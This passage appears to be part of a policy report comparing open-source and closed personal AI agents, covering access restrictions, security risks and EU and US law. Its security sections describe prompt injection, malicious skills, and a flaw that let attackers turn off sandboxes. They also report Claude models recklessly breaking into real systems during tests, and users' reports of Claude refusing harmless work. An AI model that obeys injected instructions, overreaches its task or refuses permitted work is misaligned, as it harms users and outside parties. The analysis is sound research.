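The queues in Shenzhen in March 2026 show that many people wanted OpenClaw but would rather have someone else install it. Businesses also began to sell versions that are easier to set up. Y Combinator's *Klaus* advertises a hosted version of OpenClaw that takes minutes to set up and needs no commands or API keys. The seller says people otherwise spend hours on setup. It has an interest in making the free version sound difficult, but the queues support the general point that setup is hard for many people.

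Keeping an agent running takes work too. Xataka's writer, an enthusiast, jokes that he has killed more OpenClaws than Tamagotchis, the virtual pets that die when neglected. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days.

OpenClaw's developers tried to remove much of this difficulty in version 2.0. The installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models that the person already has. It helps least when someone has none of these. The developers also moved many settings out of the initial setup, so people can start a conversation in a browser and finish configuring the agent by talking to it. InfoQ also reported the simpler setup, but neither account includes a test with inexperienced users.

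### How many people use them

Among personal agents, Muse has the clearest user figure. According to CNA, Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half.

The closest figure for OpenClaw is an estimate in The Next Web that more than 135,000 copies were running in early April. Muse's figure is about 74 times as large, but this is only a rough comparison of how many people use each. Some people who opened a Muse account may never have returned, while one copy of OpenClaw can serve a whole family. The figures are also six months apart, and OpenClaw has grown since April. For example, 569 of the 933 contributors to version 2.0 were new to the project.

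Even if OpenClaw had grown tenfold by October, Muse would still have had more than seven accounts for every copy of OpenClaw. OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub in March, nearly twice the number of running copies estimated a month later.

### How Anthropic restricted outside harnesses

In 2026, Anthropic repeatedly changed the rules for people who used their Claude subscriptions in outside harnesses. The dispute over this practice was largely about price. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for usage up to certain limits, while API customers pay for every token. A Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of heavy use could easily cost more than $1,000 through the API. Claude's Max plan cost up to $200 a month. OpenCode let people sign in with a Claude subscription and then sent requests that appeared to come from Claude Code.

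In January 2026, Anthropic blocked these disguised requests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that outside harnesses caused bugs the company could not diagnose, and VentureBeat added that users often blamed the model for these bugs. Anthropic's filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company began to restore those accounts.

David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Another developer thought a polite error message was the gentlest possible response to people abusing their subscriptions. OpenCode's team announced that it would work with OpenAI to let people use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode instead.

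In February, Anthropic made explicit in its consumer terms that subscribers could use their logins only in Claude Code and on Claude's website, according to a developer's timeline, *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic said this was not a sweeping new policy, but that it would act against abuse such as reselling. The timeline also records that Google that month restricted subscribers who had used Gemini through OpenClaw, while OpenAI extended Codex subscriptions to OpenCode, OpenHands and another coding tool.

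#### The April cutoff

On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plan limits in OpenClaw and said it would extend the restriction to other outside harnesses. Subscribers could still use the same Claude models there by paying per token, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The Next Web reported that some users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much as before. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid use.

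Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way these tools use Claude, and that it was giving its limited capacity to customers of its own products and API. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI by then, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin said they had tried to negotiate but got only a week's delay.

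Limited capacity is a plausible reason for the restriction. A company can afford a generous flat rate if most subscribers use far less than their limit, but an agent can run day and night and use the whole allowance. Google's similar action suggests that Anthropic wasn't alone in having this problem. However, Anthropic could have lowered the limits for all subscribers, regardless of program. Restricting particular programs fits better with its January complaint about bugs, or with a wish to keep customers in Claude Code. OpenAI's friendlier policy also served its own interests, because it was trying to attract the same customers.

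#### The partial reversal

By 21 April, Anthropic staff had told OpenClaw's developers that OpenClaw could again run Claude through Claude Code's command line, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a small site that follows the project. In May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for subscribers to use with outside agents. VentureBeat reported that Pro subscribers would get $20 and pay API prices once they had used it up. At Harness-Bench's average cost per task, $20 would pay for about 130 tasks a month.

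Many users objected, and some said they were moving to Codex, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports. On 15 June, Anthropic paused the plan and said that use in outside apps still counted towards ordinary subscription limits.

Users still got conflicting information. In July, a developer quoted a warning in the Pi coding agent that Anthropic charged per token for use through outside tools. He reported in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) that he had paid per token.

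### What Anthropic allows now

Under Anthropic's current terms, a subscriber may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, even if another company hosts it. Outside developers may not put a Claude login in their own apps, store users' login tokens or send requests with a subscriber's credentials. They should use API keys instead.

OpenClaw can use a subscription by starting the copy of Claude Code already on the user's computer and giving it the task. According to its documentation page *Anthropic*, OpenClaw never reads or forwards the login token this way. It can also save a long-lived token that the user pastes in, then send requests identified as coming from Claude Code. This second method is much harder to reconcile with the ban on storing tokens.

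In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. The credits should also help people who use Claude in other harnesses through an API key. Pro subscribers, who pay less, did not get them.

Anthropic tightened its rules on reselling the following month. From 12 November, customers may not resell subscriptions through outside servers or profit from personal accounts, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). Anthropic can slow down, suspend or close the accounts of customers who break these rules.

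API customers can lose access too. In June 2025, the coding company Windsurf lost nearly all its direct access to Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice, and stopped offering them directly to free users. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access that August under its restrictions on competitors, and reportedly cut off Claude access for developers at Elon Musk's xAI in January 2026 under the same restrictions.

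### Identity checks and regional limits

Providers also restrict what approved customers can do. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, people who need help with certain risky work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply to verification programmes. In October 2026, the company limited its leading models' advanced hacking abilities to organisations in its Project Glasswing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*. Switching to a different harness would not remove this restriction, because Anthropic decides which requests its models will answer.

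Some people reported that Claude then refused harmless work, such as examining the record of a Windows crash or removing unwanted software from a television. Game developers complained that it would not check the security of their own games. These are individual reports, and Anthropic had not confirmed that the new restrictions were the cause. If they were, independent developers would be among those most affected, since they are less likely than large organisations to have special access.

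Users quoted what they believed was an instruction telling Claude not to recreate specific existing games. Anthropic had not confirmed the wording. A similar rule for other software would make Claude less useful for building replicas, although developers could switch to another model.

Access also depends on location. Claude Duet is available only to people in the United States, and Muse launched there first. An open-source harness itself has no such limit, but a closed model used with it is available only where the model's provider offers it. OpenClaw users can choose from several American and Chinese providers, so they have more alternatives than people who depend on one company's app.

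### Websites that refuse agents

Even with a working model, an agent can do little on a website whose owner blocks automated visitors. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the shopping agent in its Comet browser disguised itself as an ordinary customer. Muse faces the same obstacle at any shop that refuses agents, even though Meta has arranged a way for it to pay.

Site owners may find it harder to block agents that run at home. Thousands of people can run OpenClaw from ordinary internet connections, while traffic from one company's servers is easier to recognise. But a large company can negotiate permission for all its users at once. Claude Duet supports more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, while The Next Web counted more than 50 integrations for OpenClaw, though these counts may not measure the same thing. MCP lets many harnesses share connectors, but each connection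 still works only if the service behind it allows it. Meta, for example, blocked rival assistants from WhatsApp until competition authorities intervened.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Outsiders who copy every feature of a company's harness still cannot use the models it keeps internal. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and many no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely.

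Open-weight models are only a partial substitute, because they trail even the public closed models by several months. For now, companies make most release decisions themselves, though some proposed US laws would let the government block a release. If a company uses its best agents only internally, the public could have good free copies of its products and still have much weaker agents than its staff.

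## What risks does free availability add?

The best-documented risk of free personal agents is poor security. In early 2026, tens of thousands of copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet, and criminals published hundreds of malicious skills for it. There is less evidence that free agent software gives attackers new abilities, partly because some of the most serious known attacks used closed agents.

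Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. Someone who wants help with email could use a closed personal agent instead of OpenClaw and give it access to the same inbox. An attacker could use a closed coding agent, or ask a language model for commands and run them by hand. Comparing OpenClaw with no AI at all would overstate its marginal risk by counting dangers that these alternatives share.

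Open and closed agents are both exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), this is serious when an agent can read private data, read material from strangers, and send information out or act on other services. Muse, Claude Duet and OpenClaw all need these abilities to do their jobs. OpenClaw therefore adds risk only if attacks on it succeed more often or do more damage, or if its users can make mistakes that customers of a closed service cannot.

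### Installations open to the internet

OpenClaw's Gateway, the program that manages the connections to a user's accounts, can accept instructions over a network. If an owner opens it to the internet, strangers can find it by scanning. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted more than 21,000 exposed installations on 31 January. SecurityScorecard, another security firm, found 24,034 at the start of its study and 40,214 by the end. Xataka's retrospective gives a similar figure of 42,000.

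An exposed Gateway may still require a password, so exposure doesn't mean anyone broke in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable. Techzine reports that attackers could have taken control of 12,812 of them. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but OpenClaw may not have caused them, since someone could have compromised the same server or address before OpenClaw was installed.

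Accounts of the cause differ. SecurityScorecard blamed a default setting that made OpenClaw listen for connections from any network. Censys described OpenClaw as designed to run locally. According to the project's *Security* documentation, a normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the ready-made container images are open to the network by default. If many of the exposed copies ran in containers, both accounts could be right.

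Version 2.0's installer blocks the most dangerous form of this mistake, a network setup that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. *ASTELD* repeats later, second-hand figures of more than 500,000 internet-facing installations and more than 15,000 exploitable ones. These counts may have used different methods from SecurityScorecard's. If they are comparable, the number of internet-facing installations grew more than tenfold, while the number of exploitable ones grew only slightly.

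SecurityScorecard argues that exposed infrastructure is a more immediate threat than the model's behaviour, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable service with broad access. Muse customers cannot leave a server exposed, because Meta runs the servers. OpenClaw therefore adds this risk, but through self-hosting rather than its open-source licence. A closed program that people ran on their own servers could have the same problem, and a company that hosts OpenClaw for its customers can prevent it. With central hosting, however, one serious flaw in the company's system could affect every customer at once.

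### The one-click takeover

A second problem affected even people who had not made OpenClaw reachable from the internet. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a security company's report published on 1 February, showed that a single visit to a malicious web page could give an attacker control of the agent and the computer it ran on. The flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

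OpenClaw's protections would not have stopped the attack. The owner controlled the approval prompts and the sandbox through the same interface the attacker had taken over, so the attacker could turn them off. Safeguards are stronger when a separate system controls them, as Meta says the Sentinel does for Muse.

The developers fixed the flaw quickly, releasing a corrected version on 30 January, two days before depthfirst published its report, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). On 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed proof-of-concept demonstrations but no real attacks in the flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026).

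However, not everyone had installed the fix. Techzine reports that most of the exposed installations SecurityScorecard found were still running older versions. A company that hosts an agent can update every copy itself, while each OpenClaw owner has to install the new version or set up automatic updates. For people who don't maintain their software, this delay may matter more than how quickly the developers write a fix.

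### Malicious skills

Attackers can also persuade users to install harmful software, for example by publishing it as a skill on ClawHub. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then in the store and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube helpers or software updaters, and their main purpose was to steal passwords and other private data.

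By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in the store, which had grown to more than 10,700 skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined a copy of the store from 20 April. It used program analysis to select 2,473 suspicious skills, then confirmed 627 as malicious by running them and reviewing the evidence by hand.

| Check of ClawHub | Skills in the store | Malicious skills found | Share |
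|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi's update, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | up to 7.7% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The fall in the share is encouraging, but the studies used different methods, and the April one could have missed some malicious skills. They also counted listings rather than installations. A single popular malicious skill could harm more people than the hundreds of near-identical skills from one campaign, which few people may have installed.

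The store's operators removed most of the malicious skills that the April study found. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the store's records, and all 23 carried a malicious or suspicious label. The skills from the two publishers responsible for most of the problem were gone.

#### How well the store can screen new skills

ClawHub now shows the results of three automated scanners: one based on a language model, one that analyses the code without running it, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the three disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%. To see which were right, they had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught an estimated 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed human attention, and the worst caught 22%.

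These percentages apply to 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly with archived copies, so they may not hold for the whole store. The reviewers also flagged any clear concern about privacy, money or similar interests, not only deliberate malware. Still, a clean scan does not prove that a skill is safe.

Users do little checking of their own. About 78% of the skills had no stars or comments, although most contained text associated with powerful actions such as running commands or using passwords. The scanners also produce false alarms. According to OpenClaw, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation cases in one month, and about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly flagged.

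#### Honest skills with mistakes in them

A skill can be dangerous even when its author means no harm. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills in a March copy of ClawHub. About half of the skills whose outside software they could identify relied on a version with a publicly known flaw. But an agent's input could reach the flawed part in only 3.0% of those skills, so counting outdated components greatly overstates the danger.

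Flaws in code the skill authors wrote themselves were rarer but easier to exploit. The researchers confirmed them in 315 skills, and 21 of the 22 they tested in a sandbox could be exploited. They then gave a live agent 200 flagged skills along with outside content containing a harmless test attack. The attack ran with 97 of the skills but used a flaw in the skill itself in only 10 cases. In nearly all the others, the agent's command line ran the planted text before the skill started.

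Correcting the skills would therefore have prevented few of these attacks. The researchers recommend that harnesses stop passing a skill's inputs through a command line, which may interpret part of them as a command. Closed harnesses may need the same change, since Claude Code also runs skills' commands on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

The risk that ClawHub adds is hard to isolate for a similar reason. Koi had already seen attackers target public stores for programming packages and editor extensions, so people could install malicious add-ons long before OpenClaw existed. A malicious skill may do more harm than a malicious browser extension, because a personal agent can have access to someone's email, calendar, files and messages at once. A closed agent would also carry this risk if anyone could publish skills for it, though carefully reviewing those skills would avoid much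 of it.

### What counts of security flaws measure

OpenClaw received an unusually high number of security reports, 1,309 by its own count between 10 January and 30 April. It published 535 as real flaws and closed 746 as invalid. Many of the invalid reports described intended behaviour, such as the agent's ability to run commands. Reports marked critical were the least reliable, and OpenClaw confirmed only 14 of those 109.

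OpenClaw's 535 confirmed flaws do not show that it was less secure than a closed agent, because a closed company may find and fix just as many without publishing them. Outsiders could read OpenClaw's code, and its fame gave them a reason to look for flaws. The company AISLE, for example, used an AI system to find 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed by the time it wrote. Still, OpenClaw's early security appears to have been weak. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that OpenClaw began as a hobby project without extensive security testing before release, and that later versions fixed many of the flaws.

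The best later evidence comes from an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 flaws, with two high in severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The developers fixed all those that needed action. Some flaws arose because a permission did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next. Others let a long-running agent keep using access that its owner had withdrawn. These problems are not specific to open code, because any company that builds an agent for long tasks has to solve them.

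Projects built on OpenClaw may need their own tests. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks succeeded against QClaw, one such variant. Attempts to steal credentials succeeded 86% of the time, and attempts to send data out 80%. These rates are high, but measuring marginal risk would require trying the same attacks on Muse or another closed agent.

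### Safeguards, and who can switch them off

Closed personal agents put some safeguards, such as Muse's separate virtual machines and its Sentinel, outside the user's control. Claude Duet asks for the user's approval before making a payment. Users can usually tighten or relax some permissions, but they can't rewrite the reviewing system or inspect how well it works.

OpenClaw 2.0 has many safeguards that its owner can configure. TechSpot reports that it keeps passwords out of the chat history and the model's prompt, shows where a plugin comes from before installation, and can restrict the agent to one folder. An approval for a scheduled task expires if the task's behaviour changes. SiliconANGLE adds that permissions now depend on the role of the person giving the instruction.

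OpenClaw's strongest protection, the sandbox, is off by default. Its documentation describes the product as an assistant for one trusted person that runs commands on the host computer without asking first. An earlier version of the documentation called the lack of approval prompts an intentional choice rather than a vulnerability. The agent can therefore work without interruption, but a successful prompt injection can do whatever the owner's account allows.

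Nvidia's NemoClaw has stricter defaults. It runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with rules about which files and websites the agent may use, and asks the owner before allowing a new site, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). The rules limit what a malicious skill can reach, but they allow some sites from the start, including ClawHub and Telegram, so they don't by themselves stop the agent from downloading such a skill or sending data through a permitted service.

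| Agent | Safeguard | Default | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | separate machine and the Sentinel | on | Meta |
| Claude Duet | approval before payments | on | Anthropic |
| OpenClaw 2.0 | sandbox | off | owner |
| OpenClaw 2.0 | approval before running commands | off | owner |
| OpenClaw 2.0 | block on unauthenticated network access | on | owner, by changing the code |
| NemoClaw | limits on files and websites | on | owner |

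An owner can remove any safeguard in open-source software by editing the code. For example, OpenClaw prevents people other than the owner from changing the agent's schedule or Gateway, regardless of the settings. That rule protects the owner from other people in a group chat, but the owner can delete it. Such safeguards can protect a careful user from accidents and outside attackers, but they cannot restrain an owner who intends harm.

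Owners can also misunderstand what a feature protects. Version 2.0 lets several people share an agent, with different rights to read, suggest or take part. Its developers warn that these rights are not a security boundary, so people who don't trust one another should use separate agents.

In the *Agents of Chaos* study, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. OpenClaw objected that the researchers had given the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical. This is partly fair, since the researchers chose some unusually dangerous settings. But a normal installation also has no sandbox and no approval prompts, so the study was closer to ordinary use than OpenClaw implied.

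### Attackers who used agents

Some of the best-known misuse involved Claude Code. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. That November, the company described a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though the AI's reports sometimes included passwords that didn't work.

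In September 2025, the security company Check Point found people on criminal forums discussing HexStrike AI, a free, open-source program that connects models to security-testing tools. Some claimed to have used it to attack newly disclosed flaws, but their claims are weak evidence that the attacks succeeded.

A stronger case came in February 2026, when Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Researchers at Team Cymru later found CyberStrikeAI, an open-source agent for security testing, running at an internet address the attacker had used. According to Amazon, the attacker relied on weak passwords and poorly protected systems and usually gave up on better-defended ones.

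In all the confirmed attacks, the harness mainly added speed and scale. It ran the commands that someone using a bare model would have to run by hand, so one person could work on many targets at once. Claude Code did this in Anthropic's two cases, and CyberStrikeAI probably helped do it in the firewall case. None of the reports shows an open-source harness enabling a kind of attack that a closed one could not perform.

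A skilled attacker could also write a basic harness fairly easily, as the quick development of OpenManus suggests. Withdrawing general frameworks such as OpenHands would therefore probably not stop a capable group. Ready-made attack software may matter more to people who lack the skill to build their own.

The larger marginal risk comes from combining an open-source harness with an open-weight model. Anthropic could detect the two campaigns and close the accounts because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. No provider can do this when an attacker runs both the harness and the model on private machines. For now, such an attacker is limited because open-weight models are weaker at hacking, but that limit changes as new models appear.

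### The security case for open code

OpenClaw's developers argue that publishing the code made the agent safer because outsiders could find flaws and help repair them. There is good evidence that outsiders did both. AISLE and depthfirst reported flaws in the code, Nvidia contributed engineers, and Tencent provided full-time maintainers. Users of a closed agent depend on the company to do this work or invite others to.

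AI systems are making outside review faster. OpenClaw's audit was part of Patch the Planet, a project backed by OpenAI in which engineers use AI models to search open-source software for flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. It also warns that already overworked maintainers must separate real flaws from convincing false alarms. Attackers can search the same code with similar models, so openness improves security only if defenders fix flaws and users install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws.

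OpenClaw users can keep their files and memories out of a company's central database, but a cloud model's provider still receives every message, even in incognito mode. Version 2.0 also keeps an unencrypted copy of part of the conversation in the user's browser profile, where another person using the same computer account might find it.

Closed agents have caused serious incidents too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had ignored evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had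 also entered real companies' systems during tests.

These incidents show that well-funded companies make configuration errors, as OpenClaw's users did, and that closed code doesn't prevent a model from acting badly. They are weaker evidence about the safety of products such as Muse, because the tests were designed to bring out hacking skills. The companies could investigate and change their procedures because they controlled the test environments, while an individual might never find out that a home agent had done the same thing.

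### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would be the rate of actual harm per active user, with harm defined the same way for each agent. Most current figures count exposed installations, reported flaws or malicious listings rather than people who lost data or money. Totals would also mislead without the number of users. If there were 10 thefts among 135,000 copies of OpenClaw and 100 among 10 million Muse accounts, Muse would have ten times as many thefts, but the rate would be 7.4 per 100,000 for OpenClaw and 1 per 100,000 for Muse.

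Researchers could also attack Muse, Claude Duet and OpenClaw in the same ways, with test accounts and the companies' permission. They would need to test OpenClaw with its default settings and again with the sandbox and approval prompts turned on. If the protected version resisted the attacks as well as the closed agents did, most of the added risk would come from OpenClaw's defaults, which the developers could change without closing the code. If it still did much worse, the closed agents' separate reviewing systems would more likely explain the difference. Running OpenClaw with several models would help show how much the result depended on the harness.

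Testing whether openness leads to faster repair requires a different measurement, the time from the first report of a flaw until most users have a corrected version. OpenClaw's developers can publish how quickly they write fixes, but someone would also have to sample installed copies over time to see how quickly users update. Companies with closed products would need to disclose comparable dates, including for flaws they found themselves.

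To estimate the added risk of misuse, investigators would need to record which harness and model an attacker used and what happened after a provider closed the account. Free availability would add substantial risk if attackers regularly switched to open-source agents with open-weight models and continued with similar success. The added risk would be smaller if they opened new accounts with closed providers or failed with the weaker open-weight models.

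## What do laws ask of open-source agents, and where could control be applied?

European Union law and the main AI safety bills before the US Congress put most duties on companies that sell AI systems or train very large models. They require little of a volunteer who publishes a free agent and almost nothing of someone who runs it privately. Governments could also apply controls at other points, such as hosting companies and payment systems. These controls would each help with some problems, but none would fully reach a person who runs a free agent with an open-weight model at home.

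### One agent under four sets of European rules

Suppose a volunteer publishes the code of a personal agent under an open-source licence, and a company sells a hosted version under its own name. A customer uses an API key to connect the hosted agent to a closed model, and gives the agent access to an email account and a folder of family photos. An email then arrives with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by deleting the photos, sending the attacker some bank statements and buying a gift card.

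Four sets of EU rules are relevant: the AI Act's rules for AI systems, its separate rules for general-purpose models, the Cyber Resilience Act and the new Product Liability Directive.

#### The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems, they are for practices the Act prohibits, or they fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

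Article 50 is the most important provision for personal agents. A provider whose system interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. An agent that writes to restaurants and colleagues on its owner's behalf plausibly falls under both rules. The law firm Orrick calls the open-source exemption surprisingly limited in *The EU AI Act* (2024).

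The volunteer is probably outside the Act for a different reason. A system is on the market only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge, and publishing code as a hobby is not commercial. But the Act also covers supplying a system directly to an organisation for its first use, so a volunteer who set up the agent for a local business could have duties. It is also unclear whether a harness alone is an AI system, because the Act defines one as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and in an agent the model does most of the inferring.

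The hosting company counts as a provider because it supplies the agent commercially under its own name, and it has to meet the transparency rules. If it marketed the agent for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, it would take on much heavier duties. The customer has no duties under the Act while using the agent privately, but a recruiter using it at work would have some.

These categories suit a product whose maker combines the model with the software, but OpenClaw's users do this themselves. If a person downloads the volunteer's code and adds a model at home, there may be no provider with duties for the complete agent.

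The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, changed several dates. The table follows AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | two new prohibitions; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | duties for high-risk systems defined by their use |
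| 2 August 2028 | duties for high-risk systems covered by existing product laws |

A company that was already selling a hosted version of OpenClaw in July 2026 has therefore had to mark its agent's text since the start of December. The delay in the high-risk rules makes little difference to an ordinary personal agent, because it does not have to meet them.

#### The AI Act's rules for models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind that agents use. Their providers must:

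- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their systems;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that releases a model under an open-source licence and publishes its parameters and information about its architecture and use is exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the other two. According to Recital 104 of the Act, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data its developers used or whether they respected copyright.

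The exception does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also put a smaller model in this category because of its abilities or impact. Providers of these models must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they publish the weights.

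A model small enough to run on a home computer can fall below this threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 27 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²), or about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the threshold.

In the example, the closed model's provider has these duties, but the volunteer and the hosting company do not, because neither developed the model.

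#### The Cyber Resilience Act and open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The law also creates a category with lighter obligations, called open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep the project going, but is not its manufacturer. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) lists foundations, non-profits and companies as possible examples, provided they do not directly commercialise the software.

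Stewards must write and follow a cybersecurity policy that covers secure development and the handling of flaws, and they must cooperate with the authorities. Unlike manufacturers, they do not face administrative fines if they fail to comply, according to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that not every project needs a steward.

The volunteer is an individual and so has no steward's duties. The foundation that took over OpenClaw probably has them, since it supports the project continuously and companies such as LG build products on the code. LG would count as the manufacturer of its own product and would have to deal with flaws in the OpenClaw code it ships.

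If the hosting company sells an app or device that relies on its servers, the law can cover both the product and the servers. The law mostly doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website.

These duties could lead to faster repairs, but OpenClaw's owners would still have to install them.

#### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. The new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. It applies to products first supplied after 9 December 2026, and the previous rules still cover older products.

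The directive excludes open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Posting code in a public repository does not by itself make someone liable. Supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

Some free agents are hard to classify as commercial or non-commercial. CopilotKit gives away OpenMuse, apparently to attract developers to its other products. The directive can cover products that a business supplies free of charge, so a court might treat OpenMuse as commercial.

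In the example, the volunteer is not liable. The hosting company can be liable even if the flaw was in the volunteer's code, because it put that code into a commercial product. The company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service, and the attacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the company owes. A court could reduce the compensation if the customer was also at fault, perhaps for turning off a protection the company had provided.

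The customer could claim for only part of the harm:

| What the agent did | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| deleted family photos | yes, unless the customer can restore them at no cost |
| deleted files used for work | no |
| sent bank statements to an attacker | no, though data protection law may apply |
| bought a gift card | probably not, because the loss is purely financial |

The directive therefore offers little protection against two of the most likely accidents with a personal agent, leaked data and unwanted purchases.

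The customer's choice of model complicates the claim. If the hosting company had included the model in its product, it would also be liable for the model's defects. Merely letting customers connect a model, or recommending certain brands, doesn't make the company responsible for that model, so the customer might have to show whether the harness or the model was defective. The directive makes this somewhat easier, because a court can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technical questions are excessively difficult.

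If the customer had instead run the volunteer's code at home with a model published by another volunteer, they would have nobody to claim from under the directive. National negligence laws might still apply. The table shows the main duties of the other three parties in the example.

| Rules | Volunteer | Hosting company | Provider of the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systems | probably none | disclose that people are dealing with AI and mark output | none for this agent |
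| AI Act, models | none | none | documentation, copyright and training summary; more if the risk is systemic |
| Cyber Resilience Act | none | manufacturer's duties if it sells an app or device | depends on how it supplies the model |
| Product Liability Directive | excluded | liable for defects, including those in the volunteer's code | liable for defects in the model |

### The US bills cover models and their developers

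Congress had passed none of its three main proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026. All three focus on the most advanced models and the companies that develop them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, has the most detailed definitions. A frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning. Heavier duties depend on a company's finances over the previous three years:

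| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion |
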